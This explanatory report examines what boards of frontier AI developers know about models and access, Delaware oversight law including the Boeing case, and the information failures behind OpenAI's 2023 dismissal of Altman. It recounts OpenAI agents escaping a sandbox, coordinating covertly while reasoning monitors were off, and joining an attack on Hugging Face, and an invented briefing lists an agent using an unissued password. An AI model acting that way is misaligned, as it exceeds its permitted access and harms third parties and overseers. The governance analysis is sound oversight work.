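# What the boards of frontier AI developers know about their models and who can use them

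## Which boards oversee frontier AI developers, and what do they need to know?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind) and Meta. Each has a board of directors with authority over the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual because a nonprofit, or a trust with no financial stake, controls all or part of a profit-making company. This structure is meant to let a public mission prevail when it conflicts with profit. Directors can act only on the information they receive, and most of it originates with employees they rarely meet.

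### What a board does

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's board either manages the business or directs the people who do, and boards of large companies do the latter. Managers, led by the chief executive, hire researchers, train models, sign customers and decide who gets a login. Directors approve long-term plans, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and watch how management handles risk. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, directors have to rely on subordinates but should review the information management gives them and "not accept it blindly".

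Some directors are executives of the companies they oversee. Sam Altman sits on OpenAI's boards, and Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on Anthropic's. The rest are not employees, and many have demanding jobs elsewhere. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards after it, both run other companies. Such directors do not see test results as they come in or hear researchers argue about them. The OECD, whose principles of corporate governance are an international standard, notes that non-executive directors typically lack the access to information that key managers have.

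Directors are also short of time. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) reports that boards of large American companies met 7.7 times on average in 2024, slightly less often than twenty years earlier, while the list of subjects that regulators and investors expect them to cover grew. It cites a study by Board Intelligence, which sells software for board papers, in which directors of large companies received about 600 pages before a meeting and spent three to four hours on them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. In the firm's 2024 survey, 57% of directors had trouble recognising the key messages in their papers, and 42% thought managers were not up-front enough about bad news. Board Intelligence has a commercial interest in finding fault with board papers, and its findings concern company directors in general, but there is little reason to think that papers about AI models are easier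 to read.

The law professors Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili call the result "informational capture". As LexBlog's *How independent are independent directors* (2017) summarises their argument, formally independent directors lack the time, resources and specific knowledge to work through complex material, so they rely on management. Shapira and colleagues accept that directors are experienced and can hire experts, but argue that expertise only raises the limit on how much a person can absorb. They add that the scarcest resource is the time a whole board has to discuss a subject together. Giving a board more material can therefore leave it worse informed.

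### The two hybrid structures

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since its restructuring in October 2025, it has had one board for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and another for the business, OpenAI Group, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. The Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares at the restructuring, but it controls the Group through special voting rights, which let it appoint every Group director and replace any of them at any time.

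Most of OpenAI's directors sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also oversees safety in the business and can halt a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, has the same arrangement.

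Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a single board of seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, though one of its seats was empty in early October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public that November, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Alphabet and Meta have no comparable outside body. Their shareholders elect all the directors, and founders whose shares carry extra votes dominate those elections. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens Anthropic's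 new share classes to this model.

An OpenAI director who hears something at a Group meeting brings it to the Foundation by sitting on both boards, but the nonprofit has few independent sources of information. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company and depend largely on the directors they elect and on advance notice of a few actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) traces these notice provisions to the company's certificate of incorporation.

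### Capabilities and access

Two kinds of fact matter most to these boards. The first is what a model can do, especially what dangerous things it can do. This information starts with capability evaluations, which test a model on tasks such as breaking into a computer network. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. They publish these thresholds in a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. By September 2026, for instance, OpenAI had placed its Astra model at the "critical" level for cyber operations.

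Directors also need to know how much more capable unreleased models are than public ones, because developers use new models themselves before selling them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts this period at weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A director who follows only the public products would learn about the risks of such a model weeks after the company began using it.

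Information about access covers who can use, modify or copy a model, including staff, business partners, customers, governments and other AI systems. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, may hold passwords and run thousands of commands without a person watching. Access information also covers the security of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model outside the developer's control.

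The questions a board should ask about access change as a model moves from research to release. For example, a count of paying customers is useful only after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into three stages: containment during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the relevant information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Their list is for disclosure to the public and regulators, but a board needs much the same information. It needs to see capabilities and access together because the size of a risk depends on both. A model that can attack power grids poses a very different risk if eleven thousand people can use it than if eleven can.

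### From a test result to the board

Suppose researchers at OpenAI find that an unreleased model can break out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment that keeps it off the internet. They record the result, and the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, assesses the risk and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone standing in for him, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The full board learns of the finding through the SSC, which can intervene in the decision. The last steps are less clear at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that a decision to release a dangerous model goes to the board.

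A fact can be lost at four points along this path:

1. Nobody detects it.
2. Somebody detects it, but nobody passes it up.
3. Somebody passes it up but misreports it.
4. It arrives intact, and the directors do not understand it.

In the worst incident OpenAI has disclosed, the company repeatedly failed to detect what its models were doing. It revealed in July 2026 that they had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from published accounts. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since May 12. A team noticed in May but did not grasp what it meant, which counts here as a failure to detect. Software that monitors the models' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages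 and files, and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI partly attributes the incident to the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations.

Other facts in the same story came to light inside the company but went no further. On June 27 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity with the evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Months before the attack, two employees had e-mailed top executives to warn them about security. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives ignored the warnings and told the employees that testing had to move fast to keep the release on schedule. The people who decide whether to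 pass on a warning often have a deadline that it threatens. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier sandbox failures.

Reports can mislead a board by leaving things out, even if nobody lies. A forty-page evaluation might be cut to a two-page memo for the safety group, a paragraph for the chief executive and a line on a slide for the directors, and at each step someone who wants the model to ship may choose what to omit. A board may also accuse its chief executive of misreporting, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

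Directors who receive an accurate report may still misunderstand it. A model's test scores depend on how many attempts it had, which tools it could use and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. Few people outside the field would think to ask about these conditions. The misunderstanding is hard to spot afterwards, because the minutes will correctly record that the board received the information.

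*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks on oversight by a board-level risk committee, and only three scored above 10%. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the framework and received reports on capabilities and safeguards but had no designated risk committee. The grades measure what the documents contain rather than how the companies behave, and OpenAI received its 90% seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face came to light. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a shorter reporting line, in which a team supervising internal deployment would report to a separate board of independent experts or government officials. That board would have the final say on how the company uses its own models.

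### An invented briefing

The page below is an invented example about an imaginary developer that plans to release "Model K" in five weeks. Real boards face decisions of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Every line on the page is relevant to something directors could decide.

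| Subject | What the page reports | What directors could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model K solves 31 of 50 network-intrusion tests; the best public model solves 12 | Whether to require outside testing before release |
| Thresholds | Cyber: above "high"; "critical" not ruled out, with one of three tests unfinished. Biology: below "high" | Whether to delay release, and whether internal use may continue meanwhile |
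| Staff access | 1,140 people can use the model, 38 can modify it, 11 can copy its weights | Whether to set a lower ceiling |
| Outside access | 214 people at three partner companies, 20 at one government agency, no customers | Whether management may add partners before testing ends |
| AI agents | 2,600 run on the model each day, 900 of them with internet access; monitoring covers 85% | Whether to cut off internet access until monitoring is complete |
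| Weights | Last trial break-in seven months ago; two of the five weaknesses it exposed remain open | Whether to set a deadline for repairs |
| Incidents | Four open, one of them serious: an agent used a password that nobody had given it, 19 days ago | Whether to order an inquiry by people outside the team |
| Disagreement | The internal safety group voted 5 to 2 for release | Whether to hear the two dissenters in person |

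The directors would decide whether 1,140 employees should have access to a model this capable and, if not, check that the number fell. Choosing which employees keep their logins is management's job.

The lines are most useful when read together. If monitoring covers 85% of 2,600 agents, 390 run without it. The page does not show how many of those 390 can reach the internet, so in the worst case they are all among the 900 agents that can. One agent has already used a password it should not have had. Together, these facts give a director a reason to act this week, whatever happens to the release date.

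The page would look just as complete after any of the four losses. If the password incident had occurred among the 390 unmonitored agents, the page might list three open incidents, none serious. If the head of the safety group forwarded only the majority's view, the last line would be missing. If the score of 31 counts only first attempts, and the model solves 44 tests when given ten attempts at each, the page would understate what a patient attacker could do. A director who reads "not ruled out" as "not reached" could approve the release before the decisive test is finished.

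## What are directors legally entitled to know, and what must they ask for?

Directors of a Delaware corporation have a broad right to inspect its records, but they have to know what to ask for. They also have a duty to make sure that serious warnings reach them, which is meant to cover what they would not think to ask about. Courts hold directors liable for neglecting this duty only if they acted in bad faith, which shareholders rarely manage to show.

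### The right to inspect records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes this access as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to that of other directors. A chief executive therefore cannot lawfully show a test report to friendly directors and refuse it to a critical one who has a proper reason for asking.

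A director of a frontier AI developer could use this right to get the full evaluation behind a one-line summary, or the list of people who can copy a model's weights. The company cannot easily object that such details are secret. LexBlog reports that, in a 2019 ruling on the pizza chain Papa John's, the court noted that directors need not sign a confidentiality agreement to see records, because they already have a duty to keep them confidential.

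The right covers only records, and not every message counts as one. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, drawing on a 2016 case, advises directors to ask for what they need rather than "all communications", which could include routine daily exchanges. If a researcher raised a worry about a model only in a chat channel, a director might have trouble getting it. If nobody wrote up a failed test, there is nothing to inspect. Section 220(d) also gives a single director no power to question staff or order a new test, though the board as a whole can tell management to arrange both.

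The right ends when a director leaves the board, as the court held in a 2012 case that Morris James summarises. At OpenAI, the Foundation can remove any director of the Group at any time, so a Group director who fell out with the Foundation could lose the right before a court had ruled on their request.

Nonprofit directors probably have the same right in Delaware. The District of Columbia's statute, *Inspection of records by directors*, expressly grants it to them, including for committee work. Delaware's section refers simply to "any director", and Delaware nonprofits are usually corporations without stock, so there is no obvious reason to exclude the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. But directors may inspect only the records of the corporation on whose board they sit, and the Group builds the models. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, and Paul Christiano are only observers at the Group,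 and observers have no right of inspection under section 220(d). Their access to the Group's records depends on the information rights in OpenAI's 2025 agreements and on what the Foundation can demand as a shareholder.

Anthropic's trustees are not directors either. Their trust, the LTBT, owns stock, so it could presumably use the much weaker inspection right that section 220 gives shareholders. A shareholder must make a sworn written demand, give a proper purpose and describe the records with reasonable particularity. Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025 because inspections had become too burdensome for companies, according to Faegre Drinker's *What To Do When Your Company Receives a Stockholder Demand* (2022, since updated). A court can now normally order a company to hand over only a fixed list of documents, such as minutes, annual accounts and the papers directors received in connection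 with their decisions. The trustees could use these to check what Anthropic's directors were told, but not to find out what managers had left out.

### The duty to have a reporting system

The right to inspect is of little use to a director who does not know that a model has escaped its sandbox. Delaware's duty of oversight therefore requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and to respond to its warnings.

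The duty dates from *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about a health-care company. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for failing to monitor their company, but only if the failure was sustained or systematic, such as never trying to set up a reporting system. He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. The same court's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) quotes the remark and describes how later judges refined the test.

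In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders can make two kinds of claim:

- **Missing system:** the directors "utterly failed" to put any reporting system or controls in place.
- **Ignored warnings:** the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or to act on what it showed.

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty. The court treated such a failure as disloyalty rather than carelessness, which affects who pays. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* points out that a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

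In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the test to a risk on which the whole business depended. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, and the company recalled all its products. Blue Bell's managers dealt with food safety and complied with some of the regulations, but its board had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports but gave the directors mainly good news. The court let the shareholders' case proceed, holding that directors must supervise "mission critical" risks rigorously and cannot leave them to management's discretion.

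The standard is still low. The judgment says directors must "try" to put a reasonable system in place, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes that word in arguing that the case did not change the law dramatically. A board with a mediocre system can therefore often defeat a claim that it had no system.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders accused McDonald's head of human resources of ignoring complaints of sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The court held that officers must try in good faith to gather information about their own areas, and must deal with serious warnings or report them upward. An officer who receives credible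 evidence that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it concerns another department.

At an AI developer, this duty would apply to a head of security who learned that monitoring had failed, but not to the junior researcher who found the fault. It gives executives a legal reason to pass on bad news. Directors may rely in good faith on an officer unless they have reason to suspect a problem, so if an executive misreports a test result, the directors who believed the report will usually have a defence.

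Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, partly because the claim belongs to the company and its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, if they show that a majority of the board could not judge the matter impartially, for instance because the directors themselves face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must allege specific facts showing this before they can use the court's powers to obtain evidence. They also need facts suggesting that the directors knew they were failing in their duties, because courts do not infer from a disaster alone that the board's controls were bad.

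The McDonald's case shows how hard it is to sustain a claim against directors. Five weeks after his ruling on officers, the same judge dismissed the claims against the company's directors because the shareholders had not adequately alleged bad faith, as JD Supra explains. That dismissal also ended the rest of the suit, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

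### The Boeing case

Boeing's board was one of the few that failed to get an oversight claim dismissed. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the case in a recent series in which judges have let oversight claims proceed after product safety failures. In deciding whether to dismiss the claim, the Delaware Court of Chancery had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations as true, and they were never tested at trial.

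A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software meant to correct the plane's angle repeatedly pushed its nose down. The software relied on a single sensor that often failed. Boeing's own analysis had found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but it assumed that pilots would react within four. In the summer of 2018, an engineer who managed part of the 737 factory warned a superior about safety there and admitted hesitating to put family members on a Boeing plane. The sensor problem, the analysis and the engineer's warning did not reach the board.

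The directors had no system that would have brought it to them:

- None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production.
- Aircraft safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and directors often met without mentioning safety at all.
- Managers sent monthly reports on the business and its competitors, but no rule required them to report on safety.
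- Boeing's main internal body for safety complaints had no link to the board.

The first crash did little to change this. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before sending the directors half a page on the accident, assuring them that the fleet was safe. The board held its first call about the crash 25 days after it happened, with optional attendance and no minutes. By then the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had estimated that the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected the software. Boeing's own assessment was similar, but managers did not brief the board on the danger. At the December meeting, directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, 13 days before the second plane crashed, they decided to put off any investigation of their own.

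In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let both kinds of claim against the directors proceed. On the claim about the missing system, she found that Boeing's board had much the same failings as Blue Bell's. The directors argued that they had tracked the FAA's certification of the plane and had seen presentations that mentioned safety. Zurn replied that they had tracked certification to predict production and revenue, not to protect passengers, and that satisfying a regulator does not show that a board has its own system. She added that the failings in *Marchand* were not a checklist and that boards may design systems to suit their business.

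The first crash was also a warning, and the directors ignored it. They didn't need an internal system to learn of it, because newspapers had reported both the crash and the suspected fault. They accepted Muilenburg's denials without pressing him for evidence.

Bad faith is usually the hardest part to show, but here the directors' own words showed it. After the second crash, a director, Arthur Collins, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded a colleague, David Calhoun, that meetings at the medical device company Medtronic, where they had served together, began with product safety. Calhoun later told reporters that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. Neither claim was true. Zurn took all this as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's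 officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide whether to sue the officers.

The shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 documents through their inspection right before they sued. The list that Delaware adopted in 2025 does not include e-mails between directors, so a similar case would now be harder to build. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm that advises boards, concluded from the ruling that directors should document their oversight of safety in records that shareholders can inspect. Well-kept records are some evidence of good oversight, but directors can also produce them with a lawsuit in mind.

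The two sides settled in November 2021, and the court approved the deal the following February. The directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, minus up to $29.7 million in legal fees. FPPA's *The Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado and New York State* (2021), a statement by the two pension funds that led the suit, describes this as the largest recovery in an oversight case in Delaware's courts. The payment was about 1% of Boeing's estimate of what the crashes and the grounding had cost it, which was more than $22 billion. Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021) states that individual shareholders would receive no direct payment. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, according to Carrier Management.

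The changes to the board bear more directly on what directors know. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* reports that Boeing had a year to add a director with experience in aerospace or safety oversight, and had to ensure at least three directors were similarly qualified. Its chief safety and compliance officers also had to report to the board's new Aerospace Safety Committee, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the pension funds' lawyers.

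Boeing also agreed to run an ombudsperson programme for at least five years, giving employees who do certification work for the FAA a neutral person to bring their concerns to. The ombudsperson would report to Boeing's chief safety officer, but would also meet the board's safety committee in closed session at least once a year, and could go to the committee at any time if managers were not dealing with a problem. This gives warnings a second route to the board when an executive has a reason to stop them. The expert directors address a different problem, which is that the board might receive a warning and not understand it.

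### Is model safety "mission critical"?

No court has ruled on whether the safety of AI models deserves the same scrutiny as the safety of aircraft. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* calls model safety a "plausible candidate" for this scrutiny at companies whose core products depend on AI that can improve itself. The article argues that the scrutiny can apply even if a company doesn't depend on a single product, since a fault in a model that underlies ten products affects all of them. It adds that California's SB 53, which requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, makes model safety a matter of legal compliance as well as good business.

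The article also gives the case against. Blue Bell and Boeing sold physical products that killed people, in industries with long-established regulators, and Delaware's courts have not automatically extended the rule to software. The closest precedent, a lawsuit against the board of SolarWinds, favours the directors. In 2020 hackers used the company's software updates to break into thousands of its customers' networks, including those of federal agencies, and shareholders accused the board of failing to oversee cybersecurity. The court dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts that showed bad faith. Delaware judges have been unwilling to punish directors for misjudging an ordinary business risk.

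The case for treating model safety as mission critical is strongest at OpenAI and Anthropic, because models are their main product and both publish safety frameworks that assume a model could cause catastrophic harm. Their directors could hardly argue that safety was peripheral. The case is weaker at Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

Even if a court accepted that model safety was central to the business, shareholders would still have to show that directors acted in bad faith. The SSC would weaken a claim that OpenAI had no system for overseeing safety, although that committee belongs to the Foundation and the shareholders' claim would concern the Group. Anthropic's board had no designated risk committee in 2025, but the reports it received on capabilities and safeguards are probably enough to show that it tried to oversee safety.

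A claim that directors ignored warnings would depend on what reached them. If OpenAI's executives did not pass on the security warnings that two employees sent them before the Hugging Face break-in, the directors cannot have consciously ignored those warnings, and any liability would more likely fall on the executives under the *McDonald's* ruling. Since OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026, the directors have known that something went badly wrong, as Boeing's board did after the first crash, and a court could examine what they did next.

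Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require an AI safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. This would set a minimum that judges have declined to prescribe, and make it harder for directors to say that nobody had assigned them responsibility for safety. But having a committee does not guarantee effective oversight. OpenAI already had its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when its models escaped. Stanford's article cites *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which the court let a case proceed against the directors of a company whose audit committee had received years of warnings and done little about them.

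### Who could sue

At Anthropic, any shareholder who owned stock at the time of a failure could try to bring a derivative suit, and since November 2026 shareholders have included members of the public. The LTBT could also sue, though replacing the directors it elects would be simpler. Delaware has a stricter ownership requirement for suits over whether directors gave enough weight to a company's public benefit: plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

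These suits exist to compensate the company. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims of the Boeing crashes were the dead and their families, but the case before her concerned the money Boeing had lost. If a model did great harm to outsiders at little cost to its developer, shareholders would have little reason to sue, because the company could recover little.

OpenAI's investors could sue the directors of the Group in the same way. The Foundation has no shareholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware, its legal home, and California, where it is based, are the main supervisors of its board. State attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board and could face a shareholder suit in that role. Kolter and Christiano could not, because they only observe the Group's board. The chair of the committee that can halt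 a release therefore lacks a director's right to inspect the Group's records and is not liable to its shareholders as a director.

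## What was OpenAI's board told before it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. More than 750 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within a week. The directors' reasons emerged slowly, and in most detail in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers used the former directors' evidence to argue that the nonprofit had lost control of the business.

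Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. McCauley testified that the nonprofit's job was to oversee the business beneath it, and that the directors could not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her testimony at length.

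Five episodes account for most of that distrust. Some of the evidence for them is sworn testimony, some is in documents, and some comes only from insiders who spoke to journalists.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but finding out this way led her to believe Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that she presented the launch as part of a broader pattern of secrecy.

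Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, supported this account. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to help his case, but her account agrees with that of Toner, who has no comparable tie to him.

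"The board" here must mean the outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors who also helped run OpenAI, so at least those three presumably knew about the launch beforehand, but none of them seems to have thought it was their job to tell the others.

There is a reasonable defence for not telling the board about ChatGPT before its release. OpenAI's staff regarded it as a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. Few people expected it to become one of the most popular products in the world. A manager who reported only new capabilities to the board would have had little to say about it. The release changed access instead, by letting anyone with a web browser talk to a model that had mainly interested programmers.

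### The safety reviews claimed for GPT-4 features

Three of the five episodes involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a staff committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. The DSB was not part of the board of directors, and its approval did not guarantee that a model was safe. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But OpenAI had few formal safety processes, and a DSB decision was one of the few things a director could ask to see.

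In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence and found that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from it. Hagey relied on insiders, so the account carries less weight than sworn evidence. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said more generally that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

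Altman could have been careless rather than dishonest, for example if he had assumed that two pending reviews were a formality. Either way, if Toner had not asked for proof, the directors would have believed that a committee had checked two features that it had not approved.

### Microsoft's test in India

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the DSB had evaluated it. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would follow the process when models became more powerful.

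Hagey places the test in the same winter, months before GPT-4's public release, and reports that nobody told the outside directors it had gone ahead without review. One of them learned of it from an employee in a hallway while leaving a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

Microsoft ran the test, so Altman may not have approved it or even known about it in advance. The complaint against him is that he did not tell the board afterwards. If Hagey's account is right, the complaint is serious, because members of the public were using OpenAI's most capable model while the directors believed it was still inside the company. According to TechCrunch, the episode was one of the red flags that led to the dismissal.

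### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

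Altman made this statement to Murati, not to the board. The directors learned of it from a memo that Sutskever sent them in the autumn of 2023, which had a section on Altman "lying" to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Murati had supplied the screenshots. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He said he did not know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the time he had thought he knew, but his knowledge was second-hand.

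It is unclear whether anyone skipped a review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one, but that assumption is not evidence. Murati made a narrower claim under oath, that Altman had misrepresented what OpenAI's lawyers thought.

Some reports treat GPT-4 Turbo and the test in India as one event. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, for instance, describes McCauley as testifying that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". They were almost certainly two events:

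- **Timing:** Microsoft's test took place before GPT-4 was on sale, and GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year later.
- **Who acted:** Microsoft ran the test in India. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was between two OpenAI executives.
- **The complaint:** In India, somebody released a model without a review and nobody told the directors. With GPT-4 Turbo, Altman allegedly gave a colleague a false reason why a review was unnecessary.

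Sutskever's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo also concerns Murati, Kwon and the DSB, and does not mention India. Either McCauley or the reporter probably merged the GPT-4 Turbo incident with the Indian test. Treating them as one incident would make the board's case look weaker than it was, and would wrongly suggest that Altman had given the directors a false explanation for the Indian test.

### The startup fund

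In 2021 OpenAI launched a venture fund to invest in young AI companies, but Altman was its legal owner. Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that Altman had never told the board this, although he regularly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Hagey reports that the directors found out in the summer of 2023, after one of them overheard a guest at a dinner party complaining about where the fund's profits went.

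A public securities filing in spring 2024 showed that Altman had given up control of the fund. OpenAI said that the original structure was temporary and that he had never had a financial interest in the fund. If so, failing to disclose his ownership did OpenAI no harm, and Altman may have thought it was a technicality. But directors usually decide for themselves whether an executive has a conflict of interest, and they cannot do that if they don't know what the executive owns. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified that the board was concerned about Altman's failure to disclose potential conflicts.

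OpenAI advertised early access to its new systems as one of the benefits for companies it backed through the fund. A director who wanted to know which outsiders were using unreleased models would therefore have had to ask about the fund's investments too.

### From suspicion to dismissal

The outside directors had known about most of these episodes for months when Sutskever approached them in the autumn of 2023. They asked him for screenshots to support his claims. He responded with a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three outside directors, by disappearing e-mail. Sutskever testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them.

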